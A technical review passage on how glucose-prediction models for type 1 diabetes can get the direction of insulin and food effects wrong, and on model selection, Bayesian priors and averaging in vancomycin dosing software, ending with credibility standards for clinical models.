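Type 1 diabetes destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so people with the disease have to take insulin by injection or through a pump. Too much can cause a seizure or coma, and too little damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. A model that predicts glucose under different doses would help them choose doses, and sensors that measure glucose every five minutes provide plenty of data to train one. But a model trained on this data can get the direction of an effect wrong, predicting that insulin raises glucose or that food lowers it.

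### Why insulin and food appear together in the records

Carbohydrate raises glucose, so patients usually take a dose of fast-acting insulin, called a bolus, when they eat. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* that the dose is almost proportional to the carbohydrate in the meal. The records therefore show mainly the combined effect of food and insulin. If the food acts faster than the insulin, glucose rises after most doses, and a model can wrongly attribute the rise to insulin. A model can also attribute a fall in glucose to food if the insulin more than covers the meal and glucose drops after most meals.

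Incomplete diaries make the problem worse because, when a meal is missing, the insulin dose is the only recorded event before the rise in glucose. One patient in a widely used dataset logged only 31 of at least 141 expected meals. Logged meal times are also often 15 to 30 minutes off, and carbohydrate estimates can be wrong by 20 to 40% (Shakeri, 2025, *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon*).

### Five equations that fit the same data

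In *Hybrid2 Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024) reproduce the problem with one equation:

dy/dt = −y + x1 − x2

Here y plays the part of glucose, x1 of food and x2 of insulin. In the simulated data, x2 was always 1.5 times x1, apart from a tiny random amount. Substituting 1.5x1 for x2 gives:

dy/dt = −y − 0.5x1

The second equation leaves out insulin and gives food a negative effect, yet it produces practically the same curves. Their predictions differ only when someone changes food (x1) without changing insulin (x2). If x1 rises by 1 and stays there, y settles 1 higher under the true equation and 0.5 lower under the second.

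Many other equations fit equally well. If p is the coefficient of x1 and q is the coefficient of x2, any pair that satisfies p + 1.5q = −0.5 fits.

| Equation for dy/dt | Change in steady level if only x1 rises by 1 | If only x2 rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −y + x1 − x2 (true) | +1 | −1 |
| −y − 0.5x1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −y − 2x1 + x2 | −2 | +1 |
| −y + 0.1x1 − 0.4x2 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| −y + 4x1 − 3x2 | +4 | −3 |

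The third equation reverses both effects. Only the tiny random difference between x2 and 1.5x1 could distinguish these equations, and ordinary measurement error would hide it. Zou and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 600 simulated sequences. The black-box models, trained only to predict y, often got the effects of x1 and x2 wrong. A hybrid model often did too, even though it had the correct information about which quantities affect y.

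### Two equally accurate networks that give different advice

Prendin and colleagues found the same problem in a real patient who had recorded her meals and doses unusually carefully. They trained two neural networks on six weeks of her data and tested them on ten days. One received the raw insulin and carbohydrate records. The other first converted them into estimates of how much insulin was still active and how much food her body had yet to absorb. Insulin and food act over different lengths of time, so this conversion helps separate their effects.

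The network with raw inputs predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead slightly more accurately, with a typical error of 21.4 mg/dL compared with 21.7 for the other network. But in an analysis of how each input affected the predictions, insulin tended to raise predicted glucose in the network with raw inputs and lower it in the other.

Prendin and colleagues then used each network to recommend an extra insulin dose when glucose was above 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal. The software chose the dose i with the lowest cost:

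cost = (predicted glucose − 120)² + 10i²

If a model predicts that insulin raises glucose, every extra unit increases both terms being minimized, so the calculated best dose is always zero. The network with raw inputs never recommended a dose. When the researchers replayed five post-meal periods with a physiological model fitted to the patient's data, the other network's recommendations raised the median time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL from 60.9% to 80.7%.

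Five periods from one patient show that the wrong model can have smaller prediction errors, but not how often such mistakes occur. Here the mistake only left high glucose untreated. It would be more dangerous in a planner that could also give insulin at low glucose, because the model would predict that extra insulin raises glucose.

### Choosing among three interventions after exercise

Zou and colleagues tested a wider range of models on data from a study of exercise in 497 adults with type 1 diabetes. Exercise can cause low glucose, and fear of this deters many patients from exercising. The team used 143 exercise sessions, all with logged carbohydrate, from 78 people who were under 40, had a BMI below 30 and used pumps that did not adjust insulin automatically. The models received about four hours of glucose, insulin, food, heart rate and step data, and predicted glucose for the 30 minutes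 after exercise.

The models ranged from mechanistic to black-box:

- The mechanistic model was the UVA/Padova simulator, a detailed set of equations for glucose and insulin.
- The first hybrid kept a shortened version of those equations but let their parameters change over time in a learned way.
- The second hybrid added a neural network correction, which the team trained after freezing the rest, as Meir and colleagues did for propofol.
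- The third hybrid, called MNODE, replaced every equation with a neural network and kept only the information about which quantities affect which.
- The black-box models were a neural ODE without that information and four networks designed for sequences.

For each test session, the team also altered the inputs in three ways and checked which version the model predicted would produce the highest average glucose. They drew the three alterations at random from one of four sets.

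| Set | Options | Highest glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0, 50 or 100 g of extra carbohydrate | 100 g |
| Insulin | 0, 2.5 or 5 extra units | 0 units |
| Mixed | No change, 50 g of carbohydrate or 10 units of insulin | 50 g of carbohydrate |
| Exercise | Heart rate typical of aerobic, interval or resistance training | Resistance training |

No participant went through all three versions of a session, so the correct answers come from general physiological knowledge.

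The hybrids generally predicted glucose best. The simulator predicted it poorly, and the black-box models tended to overfit. But in the three-way choice, most of the hybrid and black-box models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, which is wrong 67% of the time. The hybrids' error rate rose as they kept less of the mechanistic model. The study was too small to rule out a slight advantage over guessing, but that would be of little use for choosing treatment.

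A model that specifies only which quantities affect which can still get the direction of an effect wrong. MNODE's structure allows carbohydrate to affect glucose but does not require more carbohydrate to raise it. In one example, MNODE predicted the highest glucose with no extra carbohydrate and the lowest with an extra 100 g.

### A loss that rewards the correct ranking

The remedy adds the known answers to training. For each set of options, the model predicts the average glucose, u, under every option. A standard formula turns these averages into shares that add up to 1:

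q_i = exp(φu_i) / Σ exp(φu_j)

The option with the highest predicted glucose gets the largest share, and φ controls how sharply the shares respond to differences. The ranking loss is small when the correct option has a large share:

ranking loss = −ln(q_correct)

Training then minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = (1 − α) × prediction loss + α × ranking loss

The prediction loss is the mean squared error, and α sets the weight of the ranking loss. Suppose φ is 0.1 and a model predicts averages of 150, 145 and 140 mg/dL for 0, 50 and 100 g of carbohydrate. The correct option, 100 g, gets a share of 0.19, and the ranking loss is 1.68. If the order of the predictions is reversed, the share rises to 0.51 and the loss falls to 0.68.

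With this addition, error rates in the three-way choice fell substantially for all the hybrid and black-box models, and fastest for the hybrids. The hybrids' prediction accuracy barely changed over a wide range of α, while the black-box models' accuracy was more sensitive to it. Every model predicted less accurately when α was 1, because the prediction loss then disappears.

The training and test options came from the same four sets, so the improvement partly reflects answers supplied during training. Zou and colleagues therefore also trained models on food and insulin separately and tested them on combinations of 45 g of carbohydrate with 2.25, 3 or 4.5 units of insulin. Most models again improved at moderate values of α. This test was fairly easy because all three options had the same carbohydrate, so a model only had to capture that less insulin means higher glucose.

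Another test used wrong answers for 5, 10 or 20% of MNODE's training sets. The model still made fewer errors with the ranking loss than without it, whatever the value of α, but when many answers were wrong, a high α gave worse results than a moderate one.

### Direction without size

The last two equations in the table of five show the main limitation of the ranking loss. Both have the right signs and would rank the options correctly, but one predicts that raising x1 by 1 increases y by 0.1 and the other predicts an increase of 4, when the true increase is 1. Neither the original data nor the rankings can rule them out.

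The ranking loss also becomes almost zero once the predicted differences are large enough, whatever the real differences are. If φ is 1, predictions of 140, 145 and 150 mg/dL for 0, 50 and 100 g reduce it to 0.007. Zou and colleagues chose φ as large as stable training allowed, so fairly small predicted differences may have been enough to bring the loss close to zero.

A ranking of food or insulin alone does not show how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin offsets, which is needed to choose a dose for a meal. The method also cannot help when the order is unknown, as with two schedules that no one has compared. Zou and colleagues propose using the model only to rank options that experts already consider safe.

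Even a known ranking may hold only for a limited time. Intense exercise raises glucose in the short term, which is why resistance training is the correct answer in the exercise set. But exercise also makes the body more sensitive to insulin afterwards, which can lead to low glucose. A model trained on the 30-minute ranking could be wrong about the hours that follow.

### The UVA/Padova simulator

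The simulator made some mistakes in the three-way choice too, but for a different reason. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built it from equations for the stomach and gut, the liver, insulin under the skin and in the blood, and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The central equation in the 2013 version describes glucose in the blood plasma, Gp:

dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k1Gp + k2Gt

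EGP is the liver's production of glucose, Ra is absorption from food, Uii is insulin-independent use, and E is loss in the urine. The last two terms describe exchange with tissue glucose, Gt. Insulin reduces EGP and speeds up glucose use by the tissues. With parameters in their normal range, food can therefore only raise glucose and insulin can only lower it.

The simulator's equations contain neither heart rate nor step count, so it predicts the same curve for all three exercise options, and its choice among them is arbitrary. If it were always right on the other three sets and chose at random on this one, it would be wrong about 17% of the time. Zou and colleagues attribute its errors to the missing exercise effects. An exercise extension had existed since 2009, but the version they tested did not include it.

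In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing artificial pancreas software. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that sets the dose. The simulator came with 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Developers can connect a controller to these virtual patients and simulate a day of treatment in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology* (2012). *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* (2020) describes the acceptance as covering preclinical tests of glucose sensors and of certain insulin treatments, including the artificial pancreas and modified insulins.

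This made development much faster. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that nobody had since used animals to design artificial pancreas algorithms. But some researchers still test controllers in animals. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* (2025) argues that simulations cannot include every disturbance a real system will meet. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in people, although the simulator can rule out poor designs and test extreme situations.

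Later versions filled some of the gaps in the original:

- The 2008 version underestimated low glucose. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (2019), the 2013 version added glucagon and a stronger effect of insulin at low glucose levels.
- In both versions, the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) reports that the 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day and the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn.
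- Researchers did not all move to the newer version. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* (2022) used a commercial version with 33 virtual patients and no daily variation in insulin sensitivity.
- Exercise remained a gap. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* (2022) turned to a rival simulator for this reason.

Zou and colleagues also list stress, sleep and hormone cycles among the influences on glucose that are seldom recorded and that a model with fixed parameters cannot track. These gaps matter more for a plan that nobody checks for hours than for an artificial pancreas, which measures glucose every few minutes and can correct its dose. The simulator's acceptance for testing controllers therefore does not show that it can choose a dose for an individual patient. Formal credibility standards also make this distinction.

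### Retesting the ranking loss on simulated patients

Some follow-up work still concentrates on prediction. *Automatic and Structure-Aware Sparsification of Hybrid Neural ODEs* (Zou and Tian, 2025) removes unnecessary states and connections from hybrids such as MNODE. The smaller models predicted glucose better than the full ones. But training minimised prediction error and two penalties on model size, with no ranking term, so it did nothing to ensure that the models got the direction of treatment effects right.

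Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026), in *Interventional Flow Matching*, retested the ranking loss on 100 virtual adults from the UVA/Padova simulator. They also proposed an alternative that limits both the sign and the size of each effect. During training, the computer calculates E, the model's local response to a small increase in insulin or carbohydrate, and adds a penalty if E falls outside a plausible range:

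penalty = max(0, lower limit − E) + max(0, E − upper limit)

The limits are −60 and −30 mg/dL for one unit of insulin, and 5 and 80 mg/dL for 25 g of carbohydrate. Neither range includes zero, so the model is also penalized for ignoring a treatment.

The table shows the average change in predicted glucose over two hours after adding 2 units of insulin or 50 g of carbohydrate. The last column gives the share of time points at which the predictions were in the right order, with insulin lowest and carbohydrate highest. The ranking loss had a weight of 0.7 in the first three models, and the new penalty had the same weight in the fourth.

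| Model | Prediction error over 2 hours (mg/dL) | Change from insulin (mg/dL) | Change from carbohydrate (mg/dL) | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence network (LSTM), ranking loss | 13.1 | 3.3 | 19.4 | 80% |
| Black-box neural ODE, ranking loss | 20.9 | 1.1 | 35.8 | 89% |
| Hybrid, ranking loss | 21.4 | 1.1 | 51.4 | 58% |
| New model, sign and size penalty | 23.9 | 7.9 | 35.2 | 92% |
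| New model, no penalty | 18.3 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 0.2% |

The changes are absolute values, so a large change can be in the wrong direction, as in the last row. The neural ODE usually got the order right but hardly responded to insulin. If one unit eventually lowers glucose by 30 to 60 mg/dL, an average change of 1.1 mg/dL from two units looks far too small, even allowing for insulin's delayed action. Increasing the weight of the ranking loss from 0.1 to 0.7 reduced the insulin response in five of the six model types. This fits the idea that a small difference is enough to satisfy the ranking loss.

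The order scores may also make the models look better than they are, because they exclude cases in which the predicted response to either treatment never exceeds 0.5 mg/dL. A model could predict no response to insulin in many patients and still score well on the rest.

The new penalty produced larger insulin responses and the best order, but also a higher prediction error. Its limits are the same for every patient, and they apply to individual steps inside the model and do not guarantee the size of the final response. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues did not compare the predicted responses with the simulator's response to the same extra doses, so the study does not show whether 7.9 mg/dL is right. They have not yet tested the method on real patients.

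### Pumps that already react to glucose

Automated pumps create another misleading pattern, because they deliver more insulin when glucose is high or rising. *PMB-NN* (2026) notes that the resulting link between insulin and later glucose can differ from insulin's own effect. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding people who use such pumps, so their results may not apply to those users.

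Namazi and Shakeri (2026) measured the effect in *From Prediction to Practice*, using virtual adults whose insulin doses came from a simulated version of Control-IQ, a commercial controller. In the ordinary records, more background insulin correlated with higher glucose later (0.45). When they reran the same episodes and changed only the insulin, more insulin correlated with lower glucose (−0.93).

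Seven forecasting models were trained on the ordinary records without a ranking loss, then tested on the altered episodes. When background insulin changed, six of them predicted the wrong direction for its effect on glucose four hours later in more than 90% of cases. The seventh could not respond to insulin because of its design. One of the six was a simple linear model, so the problem is not limited to large neural networks.

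The six models did better with extra boluses, predicting the right direction in 48% to 86% of cases. Namazi and Shakeri suggest this is because the misleading pattern was weaker for boluses, relative to insulin's true effect.

Yet predicting the right direction did not lead to good doses. The linear model, which had the 86% score, chose the best of 14 bolus options in only 6% of episodes, about as often as a random choice would. The best model did so in 31%. Always choosing one fixed option would have succeeded in 47.5%, although the researchers picked that option after seeing the results. The scoring covered only four hours and may have favoured large doses by leaving out later low glucose, but the models still chose poorly when the researchers excluded the largest doses.

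A model can also forecast glucose well but control it badly. In *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2024), Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues used ten virtual adults from an open-source version of the simulator. According to Shakeri's summary, a neural network predicted glucose much more accurately than Loop, a rule-based controller, but the virtual patients spent markedly less time in the target range when the network controlled their insulin.

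## Vancomycin dosing software and the choice among published models

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for serious infections, including those caused by MRSA, a bacterium that resists many other drugs. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys, which remove most of the drug. A hospital may measure vancomycin only once or twice in the first days of treatment, so dosing software relies heavily on a model of how earlier patients handled the drug. Researchers have published more than 70 such models (Laas, Metsvaht and colleagues, 2025, *Subgroup-based model selection to improve the prediction of vancomycin concentrations*), and the models can give very different predictions for the same patient.

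Clinicians often judge a dose by daily exposure, the area under the concentration curve over 24 hours. Once levels are steady, this equals the daily dose divided by clearance. A common target is 400 to 600 mg·h/L. A patient with a clearance of 4 L/h needs about 2,000 mg a day to reach an exposure of 500.

### Combining a prior with measured levels

A population model contains typical values for clearance and volume, rules that adjust them for characteristics such as weight and kidney function, and an estimate of how much patients vary around them. For a new patient, this information forms the prior, which describes the parameter values that are plausible before any blood test. Once a vancomycin level has been measured, the software looks for parameter values that fit both the level and the prior reasonably well.

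It writes each of the patient's parameters as the typical value times e^η, so η is zero for a typical patient. It then chooses the η values that minimise:

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/σᵢ² + Σ ηⱼ²/ωⱼ²

Here yᵢ is a measured level, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for it, and σᵢ² is the variance expected from measurement error and other unexplained scatter. The second sum penalizes unusual parameters, and ωⱼ² is the variance of parameter j between patients. Hughes and Keizer (2021) describe this method in *A hybrid machine learning/pharmacokinetic approach outperforms maximum a posteriori Bayesian estimation*, although their printed formula lacks the square on η.

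Suppose the typical clearance is 4 L/h and one measured level, taken alone, implies a clearance of 8 L/h. If the prior and the measurement are equally uncertain on the log scale, the estimate is halfway between the two values on that scale, at √(4 × 8), or about 5.7 L/h. For an exposure of 500, the software recommends about 2,830 mg a day. If the patient's clearance is really 8 L/h, that dose will produce an exposure of only 354.

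Each further measurement reduces the prior's influence on the estimate. The table assumes that each one also implies a value of 8 and has an independent error of the same size.

| Levels measured | Estimated clearance (L/h) | Exposure from a dose aimed at 500 (mg·h/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 250 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 354 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 397 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 420 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 435 |

This patient would need three measurements to reach the target range. Hughes and Keizer studied 4,679 adults with at least two measurements each, and only 43% of them had three or more.

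The strength of the prior depends on ω, which modellers often estimate from small groups. *Systematic Review of Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models in Critically Ill Patients* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 models for intensive care, built on a median of 54 patients each. Among the one-compartment models, the estimated variation in clearance between patients ranged from 9% to 42%. If a measured level determines clearance to within about 20%, the estimated clearance for the patient above is 4.5 L/h with the smallest of these values and 7.0 L/h with the largest.

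A strong prior can also reduce the effect of a measurement error. If the true clearance is 4 and the measurement is wrong, perhaps because someone recorded the wrong sampling time, the dose based on 5.7 gives an exposure of 707. A dose based on the measurement alone would give 1,000.

### Many models tested on the same patients

The fairest way to compare published models is to test them all on patients none of their developers studied. Broeker, Nardecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Towards precision dosing of vancomycin*, tested 31 models this way on 292 hospital patients. *Implementing Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models*, which appears to describe the same comparison, reports that the calculated rate of reaching the exposure target differed more than threefold between models.

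Laas and colleagues ran 20 one-compartment models on 148 courses of treatment in an Estonian intensive care unit. Without measured vancomycin levels, the models had mean absolute errors ranging from 26% to 120%.

The largest comparison covers 343,636 adults at 156 US centres. In *Machine Learning-Based Model Selection and Averaging Outperform Single-Model Approaches*, van Os, O'Jeanson and colleagues (2025) used six models to predict each patient's first measured level. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was between 80% and 125% of the measured value. The best model was accurate for 49% of patients and the worst for 36%.

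The best model was built on data from only 83 obese patients, yet it did better than one built on data from 2,554 people, from newborns to adults. Van Os and colleagues suggest that the smaller study's model transfers well to other patients because it uses fat-free mass instead of total weight. The worst model was built on data from patients with blood cancers and has one compartment, whereas most researchers think a vancomycin model needs two.

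Four of the six models were less likely to be accurate in obese patients, and the two built on data from obese patients did better. All six tended to do worse in younger adults and in people whose kidneys filter unusually fast. Young adults are underrepresented in the studies used to build such models.

In intensive care, kidney function can change within days, and some patients need dialysis. Xu and colleagues tested three of their 16 models on patients at a Chinese hospital, and all three failed the acceptance criteria, with mean absolute errors above 30%. The test included only 30 patients and 46 vancomycin levels, so it gives at best a rough estimate of the errors. More importantly, the developers of only four of the 16 models had tested them on independent data.

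A model can also work in one hospital and fail in another. *Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring, Clinical Outcomes and Population Pharmacokinetic Model Evaluation* compared 33 models for newborns. One of the two best models in an earlier evaluation was among the worst in this one and greatly overestimated vancomycin levels. The babies in the new group were more premature, with a mean age of about 29 weeks from the start of pregnancy, compared with about 35 in the earlier evaluation.

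Careful model selection can work even in intensive care. *Prospective validation of a model-informed precision dosing tool for vancomycin* (ter Heine, Keizer and colleagues, 2020) compared five models on existing records and then tested the most suitable one on new patients at several centres. That model's mean error was 8.8%, and its relative root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 19.8%.

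### Why a model can fit past levels and forecast badly

All three models that Xu and colleagues tested fit the measured vancomycin levels much more closely after Bayesian updating. But the software had used those same levels to adjust the parameters, so the closer fit is little evidence of how well the models would predict levels after the next dose.

A single vancomycin level can fit very different patients. Suppose a patient receives 1,000 mg and has a level of 10 mg/L ten hours later. If we treat the dose as instantaneous, a one-compartment model matches this level exactly with either a volume of 50 L and a clearance of 3.5 L/h or a volume of 80 L and a clearance of 1.8 L/h. Both volumes are within the range of typical values in the intensive care models. If the patient continues on 1,000 mg every 12 hours, the level just before each dose will settle at 15 mg/L in the first case and 41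 mg/L in the second. The choice between them depends on the prior, and if its volume is wrong, the forecast can be badly wrong even when the model fits the measured level perfectly.

A vancomycin level measured later in treatment contains more information about clearance because the drug has had time to accumulate. In *Evaluation of a model averaging algorithm for model-informed precision dosing*, Witta and Wicha (2026) simulated patients and predicted their levels after the sixth dose. In almost every scenario, two levels taken after the first dose gave worse predictions than levels taken after the fourth.

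The patient can also change after the measurement. One study in Xu and colleagues' review found a vancomycin clearance of 5.97 L/h during a slow form of dialysis and 2.40 L/h without it. A model that accurately fits levels from before dialysis could therefore underestimate how fast the drug leaves the body during dialysis, which in this study was about two and a half times as fast.

### Choosing a model before the first blood test

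Van Os and colleagues trained a machine-learning classifier to predict which of their six models would be accurate for a given patient. The classifier used routine data such as age, weight, sex and creatinine, a waste product whose level in the blood indicates kidney function. For each patient, the software could use the model most likely to be accurate or average the models, weighted by their predicted chances of being accurate.

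Both methods did better than any single model, an average of all six, or a rule that switched models at a BMI of 40. Always choosing the lowest-ranked model did worse than the worst single model, so the rankings were informative. But the improvement over some alternatives was modest. The classifiers scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they were much less accurate than always picking the best model in hindsight. Routine characteristics probably cannot explain much more of the difference between patients.

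Laas and colleagues built a simpler tool that uses kidney function and the day of treatment to choose among three models. It reduced the mean absolute error from 26.0% to 22.8% in the patients used to build it, and from 30.2% to 28.4% in new patients. In a test on 38 other courses of treatment, it was less precise than the best single model until the software could use measured vancomycin levels. With two earlier levels, its error fell to 18.9%, so the measured levels helped far more than the choice of model.

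A model can be rejected for instability as well as inaccuracy. In *Development and Evaluation of a Vancomycin Pharmacokinetic Model Selection Algorithm*, Hughes, Faldasz and colleagues (2026) left one model out of their selection tool because small changes in a patient's characteristics or sampling time caused large shifts in its parameters.

### Weakening the prior for unusual patients

Once a level is available, the software can keep the same model but reduce the weight of its prior by multiplying the second sum in the objective by a number below 1. With a weight of one-eighth, the clearance estimate for the patient in the worked example rises from 5.7 to 7.4 L/h, and the exposure rises from 354 to 463.

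Hughes and Keizer tested this with three vancomycin models. A weight of one-eighth improved the prediction of the next level in 42% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. It helped most often with the one-compartment model, probably because looser parameters can partly make up for a poor structure. A weight of one-fiftieth was much worse overall because it produced occasional very large errors.

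Weakening the prior improves predictions for some patients and worsens them for others, so they trained a classifier to decide when to do it. When the best version predicted that a weaker prior would give the smaller error, it was correct 81% to 86% of the time. Using the classifier to choose the prior reduced the root mean squared error by 12% to 22%, or 0.5 to 1.2 mg/L. Both researchers and several of van Os's co-authors work for InsightRX, which sells dosing software.

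The classifier relied mainly on how wrong the model had already been for the patient. A version with only two inputs reduced the error by 5% to 18%:

y = 0.0289X₁ − 0.812X₂ + 0.210X₁X₂ − 0.539

probability of weakening = e^y/(1 + e^y)

X₁ is the latest error, predicted minus measured, in mg/L. X₂ is the square root of the average relative error so far, with a minus sign if the predictions were too low. In Hughes and Keizer's example, the model predicted a first level of 8.15 mg/L and the laboratory measured 15. That gives a probability of 69%, so the software would weaken the prior. If the model had instead predicted 21.85, which is too high by the same amount, the probability would be 52%.

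The formula responds the same way to an unusual patient and a faulty measurement, because both produce a large error. In the worked example, if the true clearance is 4 and the measurement is wrong, the weakened prior leads to an exposure of 926 instead of 707. Hughes and Keizer therefore want clinicians to check the dosing and laboratory records first, and they call for a prospective test before anyone adopts the rule. Weakening the prior also leaves the equations unchanged. If the patient's clearance is about to change, a weaker prior makes the software follow the old levels even more closely.

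### Refitting a model to local patients

If a model is wrong for most of a hospital's patients, the hospital can re-estimate the model's parameters from its own records. Hughes, Tong and colleagues tried this in *Continuous Learning in Model-Informed Precision Dosing* (2021), using data from 673 children in a San Francisco intensive care unit. They fitted two simple models to data from up to 350 of the children and compared them with five published models in the other 323.

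The refitted models reduced the error in predicting the first measured level by 3% to 13%. Fitting to 200 children worked almost as well as fitting to 350, but results from groups of 50 varied widely. The refitted one-compartment model still had a bias of about 19%, larger than that of three published models. After the first measurement, the advantage of refitting nearly disappeared, with a root mean squared error of 4.4 to 4.7 mg/L for the refitted models and 4.5 to 4.8 mg/L for the published ones.

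Local refitting is therefore most useful for the first dose, when the software has only the prior. A small hospital may take years to collect data from 200 suitable patients, and the population may change in the meantime. The hospital would also need a way to detect that change, such as a control chart of prediction errors.

Refitting a model moves its typical values towards those of local patients, while weakening the prior helps with a patient who remains unusual among them. Hughes and Keizer also refitted their three models. For two of them, this reduced errors at least as much as the classifier did. The classifier did better for the third, which was already accurate in general adult patients. They expect combining the two methods to work better than using either alone.

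### Averaging and shared errors

A hospital can also avoid choosing a single model. In the method outlined in *Improved predictive performance using a model averaging algorithm in model-informed precision dosing*, the software fits several models to the patient's measured levels, gives each a weight based on its fit, and averages their forecasts. One version calculates the weight of model i from its sum of squared errors, SSE:

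wᵢ = e^(−SSEᵢ/2) / Σ e^(−SSEⱼ/2)

If one model misses a single level by 1 mg/L and another misses it by 3 mg/L, their weights are 98% and 2%, so one noisy measurement can almost eliminate a good model. The weights also depend on the unit of concentration, since changing the unit changes the sum of squared errors (SSE). A second version of the weighting replaces the SSE with a likelihood-based measure, which accounts for how much scatter each model predicts.

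Witta and Wicha tested model averaging on 6,000 simulated patients. They used six models with the same volume of distribution but typical clearances of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 L/h, and generated 1,000 patients from each. The software used two drug levels after the fourth dose to predict two after the sixth. The median absolute error of single models ranged from 11.4% to 25.7%. Averaging all six with likelihood-based weights reduced it to 9.5%, about the same as the error of a model refitted to the whole population.

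The table gives the bias of several combinations with those weights. A negative value means that the predictions were too low.

| Typical clearances of the averaged models (L/h) | Median bias |
|---|---|
| 1 and 32 | 0.1% |
| All six | −1.7% |
| 4, 8, 16 and 32 | −4.2% |
| 8, 16 and 32 | −5.8% |
| 16 and 32 | −7.6% |

The two most extreme models gave the least biased average because one predicted levels that were too high and the other predicted levels that were too low. When all the models in a combination were biased in the same direction, averaging could not remove the bias. Witta and Wicha cite a real example with the antifungal drug posaconazole, where the published models that accounted for acid-reducing medicines all predicted levels that were too low.

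A weighted average of model forecasts always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. Suppose three models assume constant clearance and fit a patient's past levels well. The patient then starts dialysis, and the models forecast levels of 14, 16 and 18 mg/L, while the true level will be 9 mg/L. No set of weights can produce a forecast below 14 mg/L. As with ensembles of hybrid models, close agreement may only reflect a shared assumption.

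Witta and Wicha call a wrong typical clearance a structural error, but it is a wrong parameter value in an otherwise correct equation. They also applied one-compartment models to simulated patients with two compartments, and two-compartment models to patients with one, but only one model at a time. Their study therefore does not show whether averaging can compensate for a wrong structure. A varied set of models might help if at least one contains the missing process and the measured levels reveal that process early enough for that model to gain weight.

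In real patients, the gain from averaging has been small. *Systematic Comparison of Hospital-Wide Standard and Model-Based Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Vancomycin* compared a single-model approach with several multi-model ones in 154 adults. The relative root mean squared error ranged from 24.8% to 28.1% across the approaches, and averaging by squared errors was the most precise.

### From better predictions to better treatment

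A more accurate prediction does not always change the dose, because hospitals often round vancomycin doses to the nearest 250 mg, as Van Os and colleagues point out. If two models estimate clearance at 4.0 and 4.2 L/h, the daily doses for an exposure of 500 mg·h/L are 2,000 and 2,100 mg, and both round to 2,000 mg. Van Os and colleagues did not test how often their selection method would have changed a dose.

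These comparisons also do not measure rates of cure or kidney damage. Laas and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-based dosing brought more patients to their target exposure and reduced side effects. That work supports using such software, but it does not establish that switching models or averaging several improves outcomes.

The study of 154 adults gives some idea of what the software would have changed. Under standard dosing, only 48% of the second levels in each pair were within the therapeutic range. When the second level was too low, the averaging method would have recommended a median of 113 mg more every 12 hours than the doctor prescribed. But in a quarter of those cases it would have recommended at least 69 mg less, which would have lowered the level further. When the second level was too high, the method would have recommended at least 120 mg more in a quarter of cases.

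## Rules for judging a model before it is used

A hospital that buys dosing software cannot repeat every test of the model inside it, so it relies on the maker and regulators to judge the model beforehand. Under the main standards, a model can be judged good enough only for a stated use. The standards require more evidence when the model has more influence on the decision and when a wrong decision could cause more harm.

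*Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to simulated patients used to develop automatic drug-delivery devices. If engineers use the simulation only to design the controller, and animal studies will follow, a mistake does little harm and the overall risk is medium. If the simulation is the only evidence that the controller is safe enough to try on patients, the risk is high. The FDA likewise accepted the UVA/Padova simulator only for a stated use, preclinical testing.

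### Three documents with one scheme

The scheme comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40, which covers medical devices. The 2018 edition is still current. The user first states a question of interest and a context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering that question. Model risk then combines how much the model influences the decision, relative to other evidence, with the consequence of a wrong decision.

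The risk determines how rigorous the tests must be. According to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, V&V 40 has 23 "credibility factors", each with its own scale of rigour. The scale for the number of samples in a validation experiment, for example, might run from one sample to several to a statistically meaningful number. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) is a worked example about part of a knee implant.

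The US FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) builds on the V&V 40 standard. FDA staff explained in the agency's 2024 webinar on the guidance that V&V 40 implicitly assumes developers can check a model with laboratory bench tests. Models of patients often need clinical or animal data instead, so the guidance describes eight kinds of evidence and a nine-step process. The guidance applies to mechanistic models and the mechanistic parts of hybrid models, but not to machine learning. Its recommendations are not legally binding.

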